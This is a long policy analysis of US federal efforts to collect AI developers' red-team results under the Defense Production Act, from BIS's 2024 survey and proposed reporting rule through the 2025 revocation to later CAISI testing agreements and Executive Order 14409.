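| SIIA | Once or twice a year | Narrower questions |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | Meetings with companies on how to report |
| Center for AI Policy | Every quarter | A clearer description of the information required |
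| MIRI | Every quarter | Notice within about a week of a decision to start an unplanned run |
| Future of Life Institute | Every quarter | Notice within a week of unforeseen dangerous abilities |

Annual reports would have been too infrequent. Each notice covered six months of plans, so a company filing once a year could plan and finish a training run in the other six months without reporting it in advance. Two reports a year would have been just enough to cover the full year, but only if companies never changed their plans.

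MIRI was right that the schedule needed notices between the regular dates. It worried that companies might otherwise start risky runs just after filing a report. It also wanted BIS to adjust the schedule to the typical length of large training runs, which would have meant more frequent reports as clusters became faster. IAPS asked BIS to allow for reports between the quarterly ones so that BIS could learn of sudden breakthroughs.

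BIS could have met most of the concerns on both sides by separating the notices from the questions. A quarterly email and a prompt notice of an unplanned run both take little work, so BIS could have kept them and sent its full set of questions only once or twice a year, or when a company finished a model. This would also have made BIS more likely to receive the red-team results for the final version.

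According to Bullock, OpenAI wanted BIS to use companies' answers only to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", wording that closely follows the purpose stated in the 2023 order. The restriction would have mattered because BIS also runs US export controls. Mayer Brown expected the reports to show where BIS might need further licensing controls on AI, and Egan and colleagues thought they could lead to restrictions on foreign access to models. A company might reasonably be less frank about a model's dangerous abilities if its answers could lose it foreign customers.

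OpenAI wanted standardized questions, which would have made companies easier to compare, but SIIA asked for more room to explain. Some safeguards, for example, are part of the product customers use rather than the model itself, so a form covering only the model would omit them. A fixed set of questions with space for comments would have satisfied both requests. CCIA wanted BIS to develop the questionnaire through an open consultation and to consult again before changing it.

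### How BIS could have noticed a missing report

BIS would have most easily noticed a missed deadline by a company that had filed before. Such a company would have had to send seven quarterly statements after its last notice, so BIS would have expected to hear from it for almost two years. BIS also had a list of developers from its January 2024 survey, and it could check outside estimates of the training compute used for new models on the market.

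Finding a company that had never filed would have been harder, especially before it released a model. BIS could have looked for large amounts of rented computing power. Suppose a cloud company reports that one customer used 50,000 H100s for 120 days, or about 1.04 × 10^7 seconds. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, the customer could have performed

50,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (1.04 × 10^7) ≈ 2.1 × 10^26 operations

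This is twice the threshold for a training run, so if the customer had filed no notice, BIS would have good reason to write to it. The customer might have an innocent explanation, such as running finished models for its users, which also takes a lot of computing power.

The proposed rule would not have required a cloud company to tell BIS about a cluster of 50,000 H100s, which is slightly below the reporting threshold even at 8-bit precision. MIRI therefore wanted the owners of reportable clusters to identify their large customers, including some below the threshold, and to say how much of each cluster's work was training.

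The Future of Life Institute proposed a national registry of large groups of advanced chips, down to the individual processors. Chipmakers would report large sales and who the buyers were, data centers would report the chips they held, and AI developers would report the hardware they used for each run. BIS could then compare the three sets of reports on the same chips. Owners would also have to report large resales, because the biggest developers replace their chips quickly and sell the old ones.

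As a second check, the institute wanted the chips to help confirm their own location. A server sends a chip a coded challenge, the chip sends back a reply that only it could produce, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The institute thought sellers could introduce this within a year, with at most a firmware update to existing chips.

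A registry would have been the best way to find an unreported run, but it would have affected many more companies than the 15 BIS expected to report. It would also have needed a low threshold. The institute adopted the order's figure of 10^20 operations per second but acknowledged that 10^19 might be better, because a cluster of that speed can train a reportable model in roughly a calendar quarter. Runs on foreign machines would have been another weakness. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted in its comment on the separate cloud proposal that BIS has no jurisdiction over foreign cloud providers.

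### How BIS could have noticed an incomplete one

BIS could easily have sent back a form with a blank answer. Its existing regulations also treat a reply as inadequate if it gives only aggregate figures where the survey requires specific ones. If BIS had asked for the result of each test, a single success rate would not have been enough.

BIS would have had difficulty noticing if a company left out an alarming result. The Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to require all the raw data from red-team tests, including results the company considered anomalous, along with anonymous profiles of the testers showing their expertise and any conflicts of interest. It gave the example of 100 biologists who find that a model makes them 10% better on average at procuring and developing a biological weapon. Ten of them might have found a 20% improvement, and another ten none at all. Reporting only the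 average would hide the ten who improved by 20%, the group officials most needed to know about.

Raw data would not help if the company withheld some of it, so the institute also wanted a confidential channel for employees. Palisade Research proposed a similar channel and wanted companies to confirm in each report that they had told their staff about it and that their nondisclosure agreements did not discourage its use. An employee might also honestly disagree with the company's interpretation of a test, and BIS would benefit from hearing both views.

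BIS could also have used its inspection powers under section 705 to compare a report with the original test logs, or taken sworn testimony from the people who ran the tests. The proposed rule contained no plan for routine inspections. Even a few inspections a year would have given companies a reason to report their tests accurately, provided BIS had staff who could understand the logs.

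## What Commerce collected in 2024 and what the public can know of it

The quarterly procedure never took effect, so the Commerce Department's only known demand for reports under section 4.2(a) was the survey BIS sent in January 2024. BIS has confirmed that it issued the survey and received answers, but it has published very little about the questions, the recipients or their answers.

### What BIS has confirmed

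In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS wrote that it had issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. It didn't explain how it had identified them. It also wrote that it had "collected information responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", and it referred to companies that had completed the survey.

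The survey seems to have been a one-time exercise. The proposed rule would have required companies that had already given BIS complete answers to report only what had changed "since the survey". BIS would have had little need for this provision if the survey had already required updates.

BIS called its January 2024 survey a "pilot survey" in the press release for the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, a 2025 BIS filing with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which approves government questionnaires, lists five assessments BIS had conducted since its previous approval. One of them, a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", is almost certainly the same survey.

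The other four covered drug ingredients, flu vaccines, older types of computer chip, and microelectronics in general. BIS had said in September 2024 that it would use a separate survey to ask about models trained on biological sequences. No such survey is on the 2025 list, so BIS had probably not carried it out.

### What officials announced

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke about the survey at Stanford University's Hoover Institution on the day BIS issued it. According to the news report *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), she said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data "so we can review it". She did not say when the requirement would take effect or how the government might use the information.

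She described the reporting duty as broader than it was, because most new language models fell far below the order's compute threshold. The government also can't learn about every later training run from a single survey.

The following Monday, 29 January, the White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), a fact sheet on progress under the order. In it, the White House said that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to "compel" developers of the most powerful systems to report vital information, "especially AI safety test results". The survey was mandatory, so "compel" was accurate. But BIS had sent it out only the previous Friday, and the White House did not claim that any company had replied.

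The White House also announced that agencies had completed every task the order set for the first 90 days. This is doubtful for section 4.2(a), because the secretary had to require reports "on an ongoing basis" and BIS did not propose a way of doing that until September.

*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quotes Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The survey could not have achieved that by itself, because the order let companies release a model without approval. Companies also did not yet have to follow a common standard for their tests, according to the same article.

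Lawyers who followed the order closely were unsure what the government had done. The law firm Mintz assumed in *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024) that the president had signed a formal determination, and noted that its text was not yet public. There may never have been a determination, since the Commerce Department already had the power to send surveys under section 705. In September, Mayer Brown concluded that the White House had apparently been referring to the BIS survey.

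### What BIS has not disclosed

The table shows how far the Federal Register notice, the press release and the 2025 filing answer the obvious questions about the survey.

| Question | BIS's answer in the three documents |
|---|---|
| When did BIS issue the survey? | 26 January 2024 |
| Which companies received it? | Companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models; no names |
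| How many received it, and how many replied? | None given |
| What were the questions? | None given, though the answers concerned the subjects of section 4.2(a) |
| Did any company send red-team results? | None given |
| What did BIS conclude? | None given |

Officials or companies may have said more elsewhere, for example in testimony to Congress.

Two published figures could be mistaken for answers to these questions. BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies covers those above the reporting thresholds in September 2024, and BIS may have surveyed more or fewer. The 75% response rate in the 2025 filing applies to all BIS surveys together. BIS assumes that 21,000 of 28,000 companies reply in a typical year and uses that rate to estimate the surveys' total cost.

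Reading the blank questionnaire would settle several of the open points. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that anyone could find its earlier surveys and their background materials in the government's online database of approved questionnaires. The AI questionnaire may be there too, but it is hard to find.

BIS was more open about a survey on older Chinese-made chips, which it had announced in December 2023 and began in the same month. Its web page *BIS Microelectronics Assessments* told companies where to find instructions for completing and submitting the survey, and linked to a finished report from an earlier round of work on chips. BIS handled the two differently partly for a practical reason: the chip survey concerned supply chains across many industries, while BIS could write directly to each of the few large AI developers.

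The usual questionnaire from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have been a poor way to collect red-team results, because a test result means little without an open-ended answer explaining how the testers got it. According to the BIS filing, most surveys cover such things as employment, finances, suppliers and research spending. They use drop-down lists and check boxes wherever possible and have few open-ended questions, which BIS describes as typically "the most time-consuming and low-yield format". A company takes 11 hours on average to complete a survey.

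BIS sometimes adds questions for a particular industry, so the AI survey may have asked for such explanations. By the time of the proposed rule, BIS seems to have expected long answers, since it estimated that each company would spend at least 83 hours a quarter on them, more than seven times as long as an ordinary survey takes.

### Answering the survey did not mean having a reportable model

BIS chose which companies to survey based on what it believed about their plans, so a company that received the survey had not necessarily trained a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. By September 2024 companies had completed the survey, but BIS still thought it possible that none of them exceeded the thresholds.

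This matters most for the red-team results. Section 4.2(a) covered the results of finished models, and probably no finished model was above the threshold in January 2024. GPT-4.5 may have been the first to cross it, but OpenAI probably did not start training that model until May.

If companies sent red-team results in reply to the survey, those results were almost certainly for smaller models, such as the ones already on the market. BIS may have asked for them anyway, because smaller models can also have dangerous abilities. Companies may instead have reported only their plans and security measures, and written that they had no relevant test results yet. The public statements don't show which happened.

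In its October 2024 comment, SIIA said there were several methods of calculating training compute and that BIS's thresholds needed a baseline of consistency. If the survey did not specify a method, two companies with identical training runs could have reported different totals.

### Why the answers are confidential

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act forbids the government from publishing or disclosing what companies submit unless the president finds that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. A BIS regulation, 15 CFR 702.3, treats all survey answers as confidential, so a company does not have to justify secrecy for each answer.

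The exception is narrow. If a company reported that its model could disable control software used in hundreds of power stations, a president might release that finding because the operators needed a warning. But voters' or journalists' interest in whether the company had tested its model properly would not be enough to justify releasing it, however reasonable that interest was.

BIS normally gets around this restriction by publishing totals and averages. An average reveals nothing about any one company in a survey of several thousand manufacturers, but it can reveal a great deal when only a few AI developers respond. If three companies reported planned training runs and BIS published an average of 3 × 10^26 operations, the total would be 9 × 10^26. A company that planned 2 × 10^26 would then know that its two rivals planned 7 × 10^26 between them. With only two respondents, each could work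 out the other's figure exactly.

Even a count of companies above the threshold could help a developer guess what its competitors were doing. This may be one reason BIS published a range as wide as zero to 15 after conducting a mandatory survey.

### What a public-records request could obtain

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 business days to respond, and it can withhold records under nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information, which would include much of what an AI developer tells BIS. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, if that law gives the agency no choice but to withhold it or sets particular criteria for withholding. Section 705(d) probably qualifies, since it specifies the one finding that permits disclosure. BIS has promised companies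 that it will use the appropriate exemptions if anyone requests their answers.

Exemption 3 usually gives stronger protection, because a separate law forbids the release. In a 2025 case, *Gun Owners of America v. ATF*, a federal court in Washington ruled that the federal firearms agency could take back information it had released by mistake. Most of the information fell under Exemption 3, and so under an "independent legal prohibition on disclosure", according to the summary in the American Society of Access Professionals' *FOIA Court Case Presentation Materials* (2026). An appeal was pending in January 2026. If the ruling stands, BIS might be able to recover a developer's answers that it released by accident.

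In *AI disclosures*, the journalist Aaron Holmes (2024) requested all the records that companies had sent to the Commerce Department under section 4.2, naming Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Holmes guessed the names, so they are not evidence of who received the survey. The public-records website MuckRock lists the request as "Awaiting Response", with a due date of 20 August 2024.

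Section 705(d) would have blocked most of this request anyway. Holmes had also sent it to NIST, but BIS ran the survey, so NIST may not have had the records.

A narrower FOIA request to BIS would be more likely to succeed. The blank questionnaire and the numbers of companies that received it and replied are BIS's own records and contain no company secrets. FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the protected parts. The list of recipients is a harder case, because it would reveal which companies BIS thought were planning very large models.

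### The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's lawsuit

The best-known public-records case about the reporting duty would not have produced any company's answers. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Complaint* (2024), case number 24-0091 in the federal district court in Washington, has a court stamp of 10 January 2024. That was 16 days before BIS issued the survey. (A press release, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), gives the filing date as 26 January, but the court's stamp is better evidence.)

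The foundation wanted to know why the administration thought the Defense Production Act allowed it to demand reports from AI developers. In November 2023 it had asked the Commerce Department for three kinds of record:

- records showing the department's statutory authority for the reporting duty
- emails of Raimondo, other senior officials and anyone supervising the work on section 4.2, if they contained certain keywords
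- final memoranda, guidance and policy statements on AI that the department had not published

It had also asked NIST for records on the creation of the US AI Safety Institute.

The department acknowledged the request within a day and extended its deadline by ten working days. It refused to search supervisors' emails unless the foundation supplied their names or job titles. By the foundation's count, NIST's deadline passed on 13 December and the department's on 28 December, and neither agency had produced any records. The foundation asked the court to order both agencies to process the requests and release all records that were not exempt.

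It is unclear how the case ended. Law360, a legal news service, lists two status reports from April 2024 in a suit between the foundation and the Commerce Department. NIST joined in one of the reports, which suggests this is the same suit, but the foundation had another case with the same name. Parties usually file such reports while they are discussing which records the agency will release and when. A Justice Department list of public-records cases and their outcomes, with case numbers running to late 2024, includes three other suits by the foundation but not this one. This case may still have been open when officials compiled the list.

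If the foundation obtained the legal memoranda, they would help settle whether BIS considered the objections to its use of section 705 before it sent the survey, but they would not show what developers found in their tests.

Disputes over secrecy in federal AI policy have continued under the current administration. In September 2026 another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued to obtain the rules officials now use to decide when companies may release new models (*Complaint*, 2026).

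### Who in government could see the answers

The Defense Industrial Base Division of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the survey work. According to the bureau's *Industrial Base Assessments*, the division works with defense and civilian agencies, industry associations, state and local governments, and universities. In its 2025 filing, BIS promised not to share individual answers with anyone outside government, so associations and private universities could have seen only totals. The promise would not have stopped BIS from showing AI developers' answers to other federal agencies, including the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA, which request many of its surveys.

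BIS has not said which agencies saw the answers about AI. The US AI Safety Institute would have been an obvious choice, since it was writing the guidance on testing, and the order did not forbid BIS from asking for its help.

BIS probably needed that help. In its 2025 filing, it estimated the cost of all the surveys under this approval at about $577,000 a year including overhead, based on four full-time employees. Four people can analyze answers about suppliers and factory output, but judging whether a developer properly tested if its model could help with biological weapons takes specialists in both AI and biology. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term workforce plan. BIS had spent its most recent funding increases mainly on export controls after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and on a new office for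 the security of technology supply chains.

### Did the government use the answers?

BIS has not publicly linked any decision to the survey. It had said it needed the information partly to decide whether to invest in the defense industry or press for better safeguards, but neither the proposed rule nor the 2025 filing mentions any resulting investment or safeguard.

BIS most likely used the answers in writing the proposed rule, since it called the survey a pilot. They may have influenced its estimate of the work involved or its unexplained changes to the cluster thresholds. But BIS cited a public web page by researchers at Epoch AI as evidence that virtually all models in use fell below the compute threshold. It could hardly have cited the companies' confidential answers, even if they contained better figures.

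A full assessment might have come later. BIS typically completes its final report 12 to 18 months after the formal request for a study. On that schedule, counted from the day BIS issued the AI survey, the report would have been finished between late January and late July 2025. Trump revoked the 2023 order six days before that period began. In the 2025 filing, BIS listed the AI assessment as conducted but did not mention a report.

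Officials may have used the answers in private, such as in a classified briefing or a decision about export controls. Confidentiality protects companies, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the survey was worth the effort. BIS could have reduced this problem by publishing the questions and describing in general terms how it used the answers, without naming anyone.

### The risk of keeping the answers in one place

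BIS described the information it wanted to collect as "extremely sensitive" and invited advice on how to store it. Companies that answered in full would have told the government which models they were building, who held the weights, how they protected the weights and what dangerous abilities they had found. The order also required the owners of large computing clusters to report where the clusters were. Together, the reports would have contained information that no single company has about its rivals. A foreign intelligence service that obtained all of them would have known which model was most worth stealing, where to look for it and what defenses to expect.

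Section 705(d) limits what officials may disclose, but it doesn't protect survey responses from theft. BIS encourages companies to answer its ordinary surveys in an Excel file, which would be a risky way to send details of how a company guards its model weights. BIS has not said whether it made other arrangements for the AI survey.

In October 2024, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected that the proposed rule would threaten companies' proprietary information. This was consistent with its earlier lawsuit for government openness, because the foundation wanted to expose the government's legal reasoning, not companies' secrets.

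Some commenters wanted more people involved in the reporting process, and IAPS suggested a larger role for outside evaluators, civil society groups and other public bodies. Outside evaluators would have made up for BIS's lack of specialists, but section 705(d) limited BIS's ability to share companies' answers with them, and each additional reader would have made a leak more likely. Sharing the answers with a few federal specialists was the safer way to get expert advice.

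BIS could also have collected less. Officials could have judged whether a model was dangerous from what it had done, how hard the testers had tried and whether the fixes had worked, without seeing the working exploit code or the exact prompts that defeated the safeguards. Companies could have kept those details on their own premises, where section 705 allowed BIS to inspect them.

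## What the revocation of January 2025 ended and what it left

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as number 59 of the 78 Biden administration orders and memoranda revoked that day. The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instruction to collect red-team results from AI developers, but the department kept the legal power to ask for them.

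### The reasons for the repeal, and the case against it

The opening section of Executive Order 14148 criticizes diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Trump gave a reason for the AI repeal three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which calls certain existing AI policies "barriers to American AI innovation". The order makes it US policy to maintain and strengthen the country's global dominance in AI. It does not mention test reports.

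In written testimony published by the R Street Institute in 2024, Adam Thierer complained that the 2023 order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". That describes a licensing system, in which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it, but Section 4.2(a) let a company release a model whatever its report contained. Reporting also cost little compared with training a large model. Companies had better reason to worry about what the government might do with the reports, such as restricting exports of their models.

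Supporters of the reporting duty had made most of the case against repeal before Trump took office. In an early 2024 article for CSET, Thomas Woodside described reporting as a hedge for the government while experts disagreed about how dangerous AI would become. He argued that it would give the government early warning if the worst risks appeared, and that companies would lose little if they didn't, because they would mostly be reporting tests they already ran. He added that if a company was not running such tests, the government needed to know that too.

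Bullock argued that officials have to learn which questions to ask AI developers and what the answers mean, and he expected BIS to learn this by collecting reports regularly. On that view, the revocation deprived the government of practice as well as information, and a later administration could not quickly make up for the loss.

### What became of each part

Executive Order 14179 told three White House advisers, including the national security adviser, to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify any actions that were obstacles to the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two of its memoranda. It did not name the survey, the proposed reporting rule or NIST's guidance, so what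 happened to them depended on the review.

When Trump revoked the 2023 order, the instruction to the secretary of commerce ended immediately. It had bound only the secretary, so companies owed the government information only when BIS demanded it under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

The revocation ended the continuing duty to report, although BIS had never put it into practice. Companies had already completed the 2024 survey, so none was publicly known to owe a report when the order was revoked. Weeks later, xAI released Grok-3 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the first models thought to exceed the order's compute threshold. Had the order remained in force, Commerce would have had to ask both companies for the models' red-team results.

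The revocation did not cancel a company's duty to answer the survey, because that duty came from section 705. But Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to grant "all available exemptions" from any obstacle they could not remove immediately, so BIS had little reason to pursue a company that had ignored the survey.

#### The proposed rule

The reporting rule that BIS proposed in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) never became law, and the bureau does not appear to have formally withdrawn it. Its status has to be inferred from the regulatory agenda, a published list of the rules federal agencies are working on. Its tracking number there, RIN 0694-AJ55, also appears at the top of the proposal.

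| Agenda | Where the reporting rule appeared |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | New entry, at the "prerule" stage |
| Spring 2025, reported that September | "Final Rule Stage" |
| 2026 | Absent from a law firm's summary of trade rules |

BIS's regulatory agenda listed the reporting rule in 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024). Months after Trump had revoked the order behind the rule, BIS still listed it among those awaiting final action, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The 2025 list also included a plan to rescind another Biden-era AI rule, so someone had updated it since the change of administration. BIS may have been considering a final version of the reporting rule, but the entry could just as easily have been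 left over from the previous year.

The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers November 2025 to October 2026. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the agenda's trade rules under the headings short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn, and did not list the AI reporting rule under any of them. This is weak evidence that BIS dropped the rule, because the firm may not have counted it as a trade rule.

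Companies did not have to wait to learn whether the proposed rule could still be finalized, because a proposed rule binds nobody. The question matters more to a future administration that wants to finalize it. BIS took comments in the autumn of 2024, before reasoning models had weakened the link between training compute and ability, so proposing the rule again would be safer than issuing a final version based on those comments.

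#### NIST's guidance, the companies' answers and the cloud plan

The revocation ended NIST's instruction to write red-teaming guidance while the agency's second draft was open for comment. NIST had nothing to repeal, because the draft was voluntary and unfinished. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit agency of Congress, cites GAO's 2024 finding that an unrelated NIST draft was not a rule because NIST had asked for comments and planned to revise it. The institute that wrote the red-teaming draft survived the revocation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, as FedScoop reported.

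Neither of Trump's orders told BIS to return or destroy what companies had already submitted. The answers remain confidential because section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, not the 2023 order, protects them. They are much less useful now, though, because they describe companies' plans and security measures from early 2024.

The revocation also removed the 2023 order's instructions on cloud providers. Those instructions rested on emergency economic powers, and in March 2025 Trump reported the revocation to Congress under the laws governing such powers, in a letter printed in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The proposed cloud regulations also rested on a cybersecurity order of January 2021, which is not among the 78 items that Trump revoked.

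### Why section 705 survived

A president can cancel another president's instructions but cannot repeal an act of Congress. A standard clause in Executive Order 14148 reflects this limit by leaving intact any authority that the law grants to a department or its head.

BIS still had its legal authority from Congress to conduct surveys on 21 January 2025. Trump's list of revoked orders does not include the 2012 order that delegated the section 705 power to the Commerce Department, and BIS's survey regulations had not changed. The 2023 order had only told the department to use this power on AI developers.

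The Defense Production Act is therefore still an option for a government that wants such reports. LawAI, which published Bullock's article, ranks it among the most promising existing powers over advanced AI, along with export controls and emergency economic powers. To restart collection, a later president would need to take these steps:

1. Make sure the act is in force. The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026.
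2. Tell the Commerce Department to collect the information. The secretary could legally do this without a new order, but would be unlikely to try while Executive Order 14179 remains White House policy.
3. Have BIS define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. Companies that now share test results with the government voluntarily might object at this point.
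4. Have BIS send a questionnaire that the Office of Management and Budget has approved.
5. For regular reports, have BIS propose a rule, consider public comments and issue a final version.

The first four steps can be quick. In 2023 and 2024, BIS took 88 days to get from the signing of the order to the survey. The fifth step takes much longer, and BIS had not completed it when Biden left office, almost fifteen months after signing the order.

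### Why the duty was so easy to undo

BIS published its proposal ten and a half months after Biden signed the order, and the comment period closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the inauguration. Bullock wrote that month that reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped the rule, and he expected BIS to issue an amended version soon. That exception mattered because the duty still depended on an order that a new president could cancel with a signature.

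#### Would a final rule have lasted?

A BIS export rule shows what might have happened if BIS had finished the reporting rule in time. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. It required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, described the controlled models as closed-weight models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 2023 order used the same threshold, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the order had also used compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities.

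The Trump administration could not revoke this rule just by signing an order. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Commerce later told GAO that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completed a new rulemaking.

GAO decided in May 2026 that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. One of its precedents, which is close to the AI reporting duty, concerned a National Credit Union Administration press statement announcing that certain credit unions no longer needed to report their income from overdraft fees. GAO found that dropping this requirement changed the credit unions' obligations, so the announcement was more than an internal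 agency matter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the press release. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the rule had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster wrote that companies had been unsure in the meantime whether parts of the rule that repeated older guidance still applied. The firm also confirmed that the rescission removed the control on model weights.

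Reporting would probably have ended even if BIS had finalized its reporting rule. Companies would have reported test results only in answer to questions from BIS, and BIS could have stopped sending those questions on the new administration's first day. A final rule would still have helped a later administration, which could have resumed enforcement without writing a new one.

Congress could have removed even that advantage. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can cancel a recent rule through a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Any final version of a rule proposed in September 2024 would have been recent enough for the new Congress to cancel in 2025. The act also bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a later law authorizes it, so BIS might have been worse off than if it had never finished the rule.

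| Form of the duty | How a new administration can end it | How a later one can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president signs a revocation | The president signs a new order and BIS sends a new survey |
| Final rule | BIS stops enforcing it, then repeals it after public comment; or Congress cancels it | BIS resumes enforcement or writes a new rule; after cancellation by Congress, a similar rule needs a new law |
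| Act of Congress | Congress passes a repeal, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate | The duty stays in force until Congress repeals it |

#### Woodside's case for a statute

A year before the revocation, Woodside warned that a future president could rescind the entire order and urged Congress to put the reporting duty into law. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, also warned that the next administration might overturn mandatory reporting. It called on Congress to fund BIS as a clearinghouse that would receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities, sort them by urgency and pass them on.

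Woodside had reasons other than permanence for wanting a statute. He found it unclear whether the 2023 order required companies to run safety tests or only to report the ones they ran, and he thought the order's reliance on the Defense Production Act might be the cause. A statute could resolve this by specifying how the government would decide which tests companies must perform. It could also create an office to analyze the reports and set a procedure for deciding which models to cover. These provisions would have addressed two of the reporting duty's main weaknesses, the advantage it gave to companies that did not test and BIS's shortage of specialists.

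Woodside also wanted the government to have the power to act on warnings. For example, Congress could require a developer to give a model with advanced hacking abilities first to the people who defend critical infrastructure. Congress could also let the government halt the development or release of a dangerous model, perhaps for a limited time. Such powers would be far more controversial than a duty to report, so a bill containing both would be harder to pass than one on reporting alone.

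Even a statute would not guarantee reports. An administration that disliked the law could ask few questions, leave the office understaffed or decline to punish companies that ignored it. But the administration could not end the duty on its first day, and companies would have to plan for the possibility that a later administration would enforce it. Congress has not passed such a law. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* still presented mandatory testing before release as something members might consider.

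## How test results reach the US government without the duty

Since the revocation, no federal law has required AI developers to report their red-team results, but officials learn about new models in other ways. The leading developers let the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, examine models before release. Since August 2026 they have also had a procedure for offering the National Security Agency (NSA) and other security agencies the models that are best at hacking. California makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. In October 2026 the White House told all AI companies to report incidents involving their models.

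### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renegotiated them to reflect its own priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

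CAISI gets access to the model and runs the tests itself, whereas under the 2023 order BIS would have received a company's account of its own tests. Developers often give CAISI a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, which helps testers see what a thief could do with stolen weights. Staff from other agencies may take part, and a group of government specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials could compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons.

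Testing by CAISI avoids the main weakness of the 2023 duty, which gave companies no reason to test thoroughly. If CAISI tests a model with its safeguards removed, a weak test by the developer no longer matters.

But CAISI can't make a developer sign an agreement, and NIST's announcement mentions no penalty for a company that signs one and then withholds a model. Meta and Amazon were not among the five companies named in 2024 and May 2026. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

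CAISI is also small and has had trouble keeping a director. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A single training run at the 2023 order's threshold costs an estimated $140 million, about 14 times CAISI's annual budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

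In September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the center's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the center more money and influence.

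Section 705 kept companies' answers under the 2023 duty confidential, so the public would not have seen those either. But CAISI's reports were the government's own work, and now that they have disappeared, outsiders have less to check a developer's claims against.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating another route for reviewing models before release. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

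1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead work on a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and on a threshold for what the order calls a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
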